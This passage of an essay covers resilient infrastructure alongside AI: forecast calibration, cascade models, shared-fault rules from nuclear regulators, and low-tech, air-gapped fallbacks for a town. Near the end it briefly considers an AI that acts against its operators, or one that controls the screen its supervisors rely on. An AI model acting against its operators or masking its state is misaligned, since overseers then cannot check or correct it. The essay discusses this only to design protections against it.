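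Averages can hide the same weakness in AI predictions. Golkar and colleagues gave each prediction of an outage's severity a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges worked as intended across all events, but for tropical cyclones they contained the true value only 47.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a change in the mix of hazards, with more major hurricanes in the test year than in the year used to set the ranges. Setting separate ranges for each type of hazard fixed most of the problem, but a utility could not do this in the same way before a storm, because the official records assign the type afterwards.

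Newer weather models that give a range of outcomes may do better, since *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that they are well calibrated even for extreme heat. Results also depend on how "extreme" is defined. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts Zhang and colleagues' findings on record-breaking weather with an earlier study, in which AI models did slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. A one-in-twenty day comes about 18 times a year, so a model can learn from many examples.

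#### Systems tuned to expected shocks

Theory suggests that the same system can produce good everyday results and bad surprises. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems that people or evolution have tuned to perform well despite a known hazard. These systems withstand the shocks their designers planned for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected shocks.

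Their standard example is a forest. A forester who knows where sparks usually land cuts many firebreaks there and few elsewhere, because every firebreak takes up land that could grow trees. This produces a lot of timber and keeps most fires small. If sparks start landing elsewhere, a fire can burn a huge block of trees with no firebreak.

A grocer who uses better forecasts to cut spare stock resembles the forester. The shop wastes less food and rarely runs out, until demand changes unexpectedly. The fragility comes from cutting the stock. A grocer who adopted the better forecasts and kept the old stock would be safer both in normal weeks and in weeks when demand changes unexpectedly.

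*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* develops this point in a reply to Carlson and Doyle. A designer who gives up some yield to avoid total ruin gets a more robust forest, even if the original design contained no errors. The fragility comes from optimising for the average result, so an operator can avoid it by choosing a different goal, such as the lowest cost that still leaves three days of food in every town.

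Both papers use simple mathematical models, so they cannot be used to estimate how fragile a particular grid is. But they explain why a long run of good years is poor evidence about a shock that has not yet happened.

### How much connection is too much

AI could also strengthen infrastructure by connecting regions. Software that monitors several regions can send power, food or repair crews from those with a surplus to those with a shortage. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) examines when such connections help.

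One model represents load on a power grid as grains of sand that fall at random on the points of a network. Each point can hold as many grains as it has neighbours. When it receives more, it passes one grain to each neighbour, and the neighbours may overflow in turn. Most of these cascades are small, but a few spread across nearly the whole network.

Brummitt and colleagues then joined two networks. As they raised the share of points with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade across more than half of one network fell by as much as 70%, because the neighbour absorbed the excess load. With many more links, large cascades became more common again. Each added link let cascades spread in from the neighbour and increased the load the combined system could carry, which made bigger cascades possible.

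In the model, isolated networks had the fewest small cascades but more of the largest ones, so an operator should not judge success by the number of small outages. What suits one network may not suit both together, because links that protected each network could still allow larger cascades across the whole system.

The 7.5% figure comes from simulated networks, so no grid should adopt it as a target. Brummitt and colleagues also used the layout of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 points and only eight lines between them, but the sand in their model does not move through a network the way electricity does. The model covers cascades, which are failures that spread along links, but two AI systems with the same flaw can fail together without being linked. The model's lesson applies best to AI that moves supplies between regions. Some sharing is valuable, provided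 each region can cut the connection and keep its own reserve.

### When AI is a net gain

Using AI only in the main system is usually the best arrangement. In the example, if AI halves the main system's failures, leaves the backup unchanged and adds no shared causes of failure, the chance that both fail drops from 2 to about 1.5 in 10,000. However, a main system that rarely fails gives staff fewer chances to use the backup and managers fewer reasons to pay for it. If this neglect raises the backup's own failure rate from 1% to 2%, the entire gain disappears. An operator who puts AI in the main system should therefore spend part of the savings on testing the backup and practising with it.

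Using AI only in the backup makes sense if the AI does its work before the emergency. Backups sit idle, so their faults stay hidden. A program that analyzes a generator's monthly test runs could detect a worn fuel pump weeks before a storm, and once a mechanic has replaced the pump, the benefit no longer depends on the program. Using AI to run the backup during the emergency is much riskier, because its first real use may come in conditions that are new to it. Using AI this way is acceptable if the backup can start and run with the AI switched off.

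Using AI in both systems can still be a net gain under stricter conditions. The operator needs evidence that AI greatly reduces failures in each system, and a joint test on extreme cases that shows few shared failures. The two systems should not depend on the same model, training data, servers or access rights, or receive updates at the same time. Since no test can show that β is below 3.5% in a catastrophe nobody has seen, people must also be able to survive a joint failure, either because the service can wait until staff restore it or because something without AI can meet basic needs in the meantime.

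Two emergency call centres that both use AI translation could meet these conditions if they rent different models and keep human interpreters on call.

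## Low-tech and air-gapped fallbacks

People who argue for low-tech fallbacks conclude that operators should keep some fallbacks free of AI and networks. Human interpreters, for example, work without AI. Even a crude fallback can help a lot. In the earlier example, where AI runs both the main system and its backup and the two share many causes of failure, both fail about 5.2 times in 10,000. Adding a third AI system of the same kind lowers the rate of total failure only to about 5.0 in 10,000, because the shared cause stops all three. Adding a hand-operated system that fails one time in five instead lowers it to about 1.0.

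That result holds only if the hand-operated system still works four times in five when the other two have failed. Success here includes supplying only a trickle of power. Whether a real fallback would do as well depends on what "low-tech" means, and people use the term in several ways.

### Analog, manual, air-gapped and free of AI

An analog device works through physical quantities such as pressure, weight or voltage and contains no software. A manually operated system relies on people and local controls. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. An AI-free system uses no trained model in its decisions. A system can have any of these properties without the others.

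| Example | Analog | Manual | Air-gapped | Free of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| German solar inverters before 2011 | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Offline controller with a small predictive model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paper dispatch cards used with an AI translation app | Mostly | Yes | No | No |

Outsiders can also trigger old-fashioned equipment. In April 2017 somebody set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens in the middle of the night, apparently by imitating the radio tones that control them.

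Each property blocks different causes of failure.

| Property | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Analog | Software faults, bad updates, forged digital commands | Wear, flooding, a badly chosen setting |
| Manual | Automated decisions that go wrong in unfamiliar conditions | Lost skills, exhaustion, false information |
| Air-gapped | Remote attacks, cloud outages, updates that reach everyone at once | Flaws already inside, infected USB sticks, insiders |
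| Free of AI | Errors that models share, gaps in training data, a hostile AI inside the fallback | Ordinary bugs and badly chosen fixed rules |

Devices can shut down together even without AI or a network, as the German inverters could have because they all had the same setting. Besides avoiding AI and networks, a fallback should therefore work by a different means from the main system, or at least have different settings.

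The properties also differ in cost. Switching off an AI adviser may cost almost nothing, while replacing digital controls with analog ones can mean rebuilding a plant. An operator mainly worried about a cloud outage can keep its software and run it on site.

### The "retro" bill

The best-known attempt to write low-tech protection into law is the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, sponsored by Senators Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Jim Risch, a Republican from Idaho. It had its first Senate hearing in 2016. In *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017), King's office described a "retro" approach of replacing key computer-connected devices with analog and human-operated ones, so that an attacker would have to touch the equipment. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid partly inspired the bill.

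The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2018, but the House did not act before the session ended, according to Senator Jim Risch's office in *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2019). The sponsors reintroduced it the next month, and Congress then added it to the annual defence bill, which passed the House 377 to 48, as SecurityWeek reported. The defence bill became law in December 2019.

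The law funded research but did not require utilities to install anything. It set up a two-year pilot at the national laboratories with companies that volunteered. The pilot was to evaluate "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built control systems and physical controls, according to the enacted text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The task force's results look rather different from the "retro" idea. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems, a reference design for secure networks, a searchable table of more than 75 standards and a national engineering strategy. It includes no analog device and no field trial of one. Experts from 35 organisations took part. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive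 Task Force (SEI-ETF)* page adds that some products might still be in draft when the work ended.

So the pilot did not show whether analog backups work. Its most lasting product was the strategy, in which engineers design equipment so that a cyberattack can do less harm.

### Putting the worst outcome out of reach

That strategy builds on Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory (INL). It began in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money, according to Oberhaus's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (2025). Engineers using it assume that a skilled attacker who targets a network will get in. They then ask what the attacker could do there, and change the equipment so that the worst outcome becomes physically impossible or much less harmful.

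A plant that heats a town can illustrate the method's four steps.

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** Managers choose the outcomes they most need to prevent. For an electric utility, Idaho National Laboratory suggests the loss of power to a large section of customers for more than two days. The heating plant might choose a burst boiler in January, because a replacement could take months.

2. **System-of-systems analysis.** Engineers trace everything that affects the boiler's pressure. This includes the burner, its controller, the pressure sensor, the water pump and the manufacturer's remote connection.

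3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack as an intruder would. The intruder might come in through the manufacturer's connection, raise the pressure setting and make the operators' screen show a normal reading.

4. **Mitigations and protections.** The team breaks that path. It might remove the remote connection, and make sure the boiler has a relief valve with a spring that holds it shut. When steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens. It accepts no commands, so an intruder with full control of the computers cannot keep it closed.

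*Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Wright, Lampe and Chanoski, 2024), a workbook for engineers, also uses a relief valve as its example. The valve limits the damage, but the intruder could still turn the burner off and leave the town without heat until somebody restarted it by hand. That would take hours, rather than the months needed to replace a boiler.

Boilers have had relief valves since long before computers. The method is more useful where no such physical limit exists, or where a digital upgrade has removed one. It can also save money by narrowing the problem. INL and a large natural gas company examined thousands of miles of pipeline to learn how an attacker could cut off fuel to power stations. They found a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

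Federal funding for the programme has passed $40 million since 2018, and INL has carried out more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military sites. Oberhaus reports that the first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, succeeded and changed how the company ran its digital systems. This account comes from the laboratory that invented the method, and it gives no figures on attacks stopped or outages avoided. The engineering logic is persuasive without them, but such figures would help a utility decide how much to spend.

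#### The treadmill argument

In the 2026 essay *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues that AI makes this approach more urgent. For about thirty years, attackers kept finding new techniques and defenders kept catching up, which worked as long as the gap stayed small enough to close. Steffenson doubts that defenders can keep pace with models as good at finding flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, and recommends that they keep defending networks but stop relying on that defence for functions that must not fail.

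Steffenson manages research on this subject at INL, so the recommendation is no surprise. The essay's economic argument is its weakest part. It calls redesign a one-time investment and digital defence an open-ended cost, but gives no amounts. Redesign has running costs too, because people have to test the valves and practise the restart. The utility would still need network security for billing, customer data and everything else it left online.

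The point about attackers is stronger, because better AI can make it easier to break into a boiler's controller but does not affect the spring in the valve.

### How nuclear regulators treat shared software faults

Nuclear regulators have worried about common-mode failure since at least 1969. A reactor's protection system has several channels, so that one broken sensor cannot prevent a shutdown. But if every channel runs the same program, one hidden flaw in it can disable them all. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers, warns that unexpected stresses or plant conditions can trigger such a flaw. This risk is an example of the third premise of the argument for low-tech fallbacks.

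In simplified form, reviewers ask four questions.

1. **How much does the system matter?** The system that shuts down the reactor needs a full analysis. The one that cools the control room needs a lighter one, since staff have other ways to manage the temperature.
2. **Can the company rule out a shared fault?** It can build the system from different designs, or test a simple device completely.
3. **If not, can the plant cope?** The company may show that the consequences would be acceptable or the risk low, or that other measures are adequate. Otherwise it must provide a different means of keeping the reactor safe.
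4. **Can people see what is happening and act?** The control room needs displays and manual controls, unlikely to fail along with the digital system, for the most important functions, such as cooling the core. A company can propose another arrangement if it is equally safe.

The different means in the third question may be automatic, or manual if people can act in time. It doesn't have to be analog, and even the manual controls in the fourth question may run through digital equipment. The NRC is stricter about what the different designs share. A company that relies on them to rule out a shared fault must show that they have no common power supply or maintenance tool whose failure could disable them all. Many utilities would fail that test, such as those whose technicians plug the same laptop into the main controller and the backup.

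Complete testing is possible only for very simple devices, because it has to cover every combination and sequence of inputs. A device with 20 on-off inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With 60 inputs there are about 10¹⁸, and checking them at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. No one could completely test an AI model that reads thousands of numbers, which is a better reason to keep AI out of a last line of defence than a general distrust of new technology.

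American nuclear policy on shared faults has become more flexible. Under a 1993 policy, companies had to provide a backup that worked differently whenever a shared fault could disable a safety function. In 2022, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff asked for permission to make exceptions based on risk, and the commissioners agreed the next year, with edits.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had significant concerns about the heavily computerised controls of the EPR, a large French-designed reactor. The designers responded by lowering the reliability they claimed for the computers and adding a safety system that uses none. They also added manual controls and made the link from the protection system to less important systems one-way. EDF Energy lists the computer-free system among the plant's automation systems, so a backup can act automatically without computers.

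*Nuclear Energy Agency’s Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure* (Garcia) describes a shared framework that regulators from several countries are drafting. In the draft, diversity is the main defence against design faults, and simplicity makes such faults less likely. According to the framework, the best solution may lie outside the control system, for example in a reactor that stays safe through its physical design.

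Nuclear safety equipment does not have to stay analog. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one, the first such approval for an operating American plant. The modernisation project costs $167 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved*. The approval is a counterexample to the argument that nuclear practice proves old technology is safer.

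A nuclear company has to show that its backup is unlikely to share the main system's fault. Other industries could adopt the same burden of proof, which grocers and grid operators usually don't face.

### A minimum level of service

A fallback also needs a specific target so that engineers know what to build. *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report to President Biden by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose working group included Geer, recommends setting minimum levels of service that essential industries must deliver even when their systems are failing. It proposes writing these minimums in the form "no more than X people go without a service for more than Y days."

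The advisers would also limit how far any single failure can spread. They cite a failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration as a warning. In January 2023 its system for sending safety notices to pilots failed, and about 9,000 flights were delayed because pilots could not take off without the notices. Another way of delivering the notices would have let the planes leave. The advisers think making the system itself more reliable would have helped less, because people come to depend even more on a part that has just been strengthened.

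This approach lets a town meet its target with hand pumps or with an AI, as long as it can show in a stress test that the service continues. It also makes trade-offs visible, because a council that promises water within one day has to pay for more crews than one that promises it within three.

But the report doesn't give values for X and Y. Companies would report their results voluntarily, and the public would see only industry-wide results, not which companies had fallen short. The advisers do want legislation to make more of the results public, which would put some pressure on companies to meet the targets. Stress tests can also cover only the disasters that someone has thought of.

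### Objections to low-tech fallbacks

#### Air gaps leak

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant's control system had no internet connection. The software spread on USB sticks and through contractors' computers, and it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

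INL's early paper on the method states that no means of separation "can be maintained" against modern attackers. Some air gaps are incomplete from the start. In the fictional small-town power project in Wright and colleagues' workbook, the planners expect many suppliers to demand remote access as a condition of the warranty. An air gap can also hide problems, because nobody at headquarters sees a warning light in a disconnected building.

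An imperfect air gap can still be worth having. It would have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike update, and it forces an attacker to prepare a special route into each site. A fallback with one fixed job needs few updates, and technicians can install them by hand after testing them on a spare machine. For monitoring, a one-way device can send readings out without letting commands in. The NRC accepts such devices for reactors.

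Stuxnet probably took the resources of a state, but AI may allow similar attacks with fewer resources. This is a reason to combine the air gap with a physical limit, such as a relief valve, that still works after the air gap has failed. It is also a reason to install a gauge that takes its reading directly from the machine, so that operators can check what the screen shows.

#### Manual fallbacks have shared causes too

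Three emergency plans may each look sound but rely on the same electrician, fuel depot and bridge. A beta factor for manual systems would include these shared dependencies, and it could be high. After Hurricane Sandy, for example, ambulances competed for scarce fuel with nurses trying to get to work.

Printed records go out of date as well. If a dispatch centre prints its address list once a year, the list is six months old on average when it is needed, and new streets will be missing. A printed phone list also requires working phones.

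Most of these links are easy to find. A town can compare all its emergency plans and count each person, vehicle and litre of fuel only once. It can print its records every month and date each page, as the Hydro sales manager in Belgium did with orders every Monday. It can store fuel where it will be used and recruit people who live within walking distance. Some shared causes of failure will remain. An epidemic could keep half of every team at home, so each team needs more trained people than it has posts.

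#### Spare parts and experts disappear

Limerick's two reactors began operating in 1986 and 1990 and are licensed until 2044 and 2049. Parts for a sixty-year-old analog controller may be impossible to buy, and the people who understood it will have retired. A replacement can also introduce software unnoticed. Garcia gives the example of a device whose new version contains software for the first time but keeps the old model number.

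This is a good objection to keeping old equipment but a much weaker one to keeping simple equipment. Simple equipment can be new. The EPR's computer-free safety system, for example, was part of a new design, and factories still make relief valves, hand pumps and mechanical float switches in large numbers for ordinary customers. An operator should choose parts like these, keep spares and open each replacement to check what is inside. A one-off analog controller that only a few retired engineers understand is a poor fallback, and a modern digital controller without a network connection might be better.

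#### Less service, and bills in quiet years

Low-tech systems carry less load. They also cost money every year, usually without any visible benefit, so they are easy to cut when budgets are tight.

Planners can deal with limited capacity by promising less, as with a grid run by hand. A fallback that supplies only water, basic food and rescue can be small, which makes it easier to staff and test. Towns can offset some of the cost by using stored supplies before they spoil. Town lorries can burn the diesel before it goes stale, and school kitchens can cook the oldest rice. A town can then estimate roughly whether the remaining cost is worth paying as insurance.

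### A worked example for one town

The design below starts from a project that Wright and colleagues invented for their workbook. The project is a microgrid, a local network that can run when the main grid is down. It can supply 2 megawatts and serves 25 blocks of a small city, including the fire and police stations, housing for vulnerable people, and a building that serves as an emergency shelter and food pantry. Readers of the workbook make the engineering decisions themselves. The design here puts such a microgrid in a town of 10,000 people and adds a last-resort fallback in case the microgrid fails. The figures from here on are illustrative.

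#### Electricity

The town uses about 10 megawatts on an average day, and the microgrid could meet a fifth of that. AI may schedule the microgrid's batteries and solar panels because the town also has two backup diesel generators. Each can supply 400 kilowatts by itself, which is enough for water and sewage pumps, a clinic, the shelter, cold storage and the emergency services.

At full load, each generator burns about 2,600 litres of diesel a day and has its own 36,000-litre tank, enough for about two weeks. The two generators stand on different sites above flood level, so a failure like the one at NYU Langone, where one fuel vault served every generator, could not stop both. They come from different manufacturers, and at least one starts and runs without software. Each has a mechanical device that stops the engine if it spins too fast.

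#### Food

A person can live on about 0.6 kilograms of rice or other dry staples a day, which provides roughly 2,100 kilocalories. Feeding 10,000 people for two weeks would take 84 tonnes, which would cost $84,000 at a dollar a kilogram. A better reserve would include beans and oil.

Software may forecast demand and rotate the stock, but it must not be able to reduce the total. The simplest safeguard is a separate locked store with a paper ledger, so that a program tuned to cut waste never classifies the reserve as surplus. Staff hand out food once a week at five sites. Each site serves about 800 households, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes with four tables and two minutes per household.

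#### Dispatch

Americans make about 240 million emergency calls a year. At that rate, this town would get about 20 a day. Two call takers who each need four minutes to fill in a paper card can handle 30 calls an hour, so the desk could cope with a day ten times busier than usual unless most of the calls came at once. The paper desk has a wall map, its own radios and a list of local people who speak other languages. If the phones fail, residents walk to a fire station, where a firefighter passes on the message by radio.

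| | Electricity | Food reserve | Dispatch desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays manual or mechanical | Starting generators, choosing which buildings get power, stopping an engine that runs too fast | Opening the store, handing out food | Cards, wall map, radio |
| May use AI | Scheduling the microgrid, studying generator test runs | Forecasting demand, rotating stock | Transcribing and translating calls, suggesting crews |
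| How the two are separated | A hand-operated switch, and a one-way link for readings | A separate store and a paper ledger | A different room and different radios, with no copy of the main software |
| Drill | Monthly run at full load | A handout at one site twice a year | One hour a week on paper, alongside the normal desk |
| Promise | Power for essential buildings within 4 hours, for 14 days | 2,100 kilocalories a day for everyone from the third day, for 14 days | An answer to every life-threatening call, and a crew if the roads are passable |

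The generators need two people on duty at all times and the dispatch desk needs three. If everyone works 56 hours a week, covering both takes 15 people. The food sites need at least 20 other people on handout days. Once a year the town should run everything together for 72 hours without AI, because separate drills would not show whether two teams were counting on the same van.

If the arrangement costs $200,000 a year, or $20 per resident, and the town needs it once a century, each use costs $20 million. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the fallback would be worth its cost if it saved two lives each time. That seems easily achievable in a town without clean water or rescue for two weeks. If the town needs it only once in a thousand years, it would have to save about 15 lives each time, which is still plausible but much less certain.

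Two weeks would cover a severe storm and many cyberattacks. It would be far too little after a nuclear war, but it would give a government time to organise deliveries before people went hungry.

### Full disconnection or a hybrid

The town's microgrid is a hybrid, in which AI advises or acts within limits that simple, independent devices enforce. The town's last-resort generators are almost fully disconnected. A one-way link carries readings out, so AI can study their test runs but cannot send them commands.

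A hybrid keeps most of the benefits of AI during normal operation. If the AI makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, the mechanical device still stops the engine before it breaks. This is close to what INL recommends, and it suits most main systems.

But such devices prevent only the harms that engineers foresaw. An AI could stay within every limit and still leave the batteries empty on the evening before a storm. Engineers could add a simple circuit that always holds back a third of the charge, but only if they foresaw the problem. The devices also need different settings from site to site, or they could all act at once, like the German inverters.

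Operators of a hybrid also need their own view of the equipment, because people who supervise an AI through a screen it controls have no independent check on it. The NRC warns that people may take longer to sort out a system that starts only partly while its display shows a full start than one that does not start at all.

Full disconnection protects against mistakes nobody foresaw, including those of an AI that acts against its operators. However, a disconnected system delivers far less service, and people lose the ability to run it if they don't practise. It would be a bad way to run a town every day, but it makes sense as the last layer of backup, when the alternative is no service.

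A town that cannot afford both a microgrid and a disconnected layer should probably start with the disconnected layer and keep it very small, with just water pumps, a radio desk and a store of food. The microgrid would help more often, but its limit devices mainly protect machines, and after a catastrophe people need something that still works when the machines have stopped. A town with frequent storms and a reliable neighbour could reasonably start with the microgrid instead.
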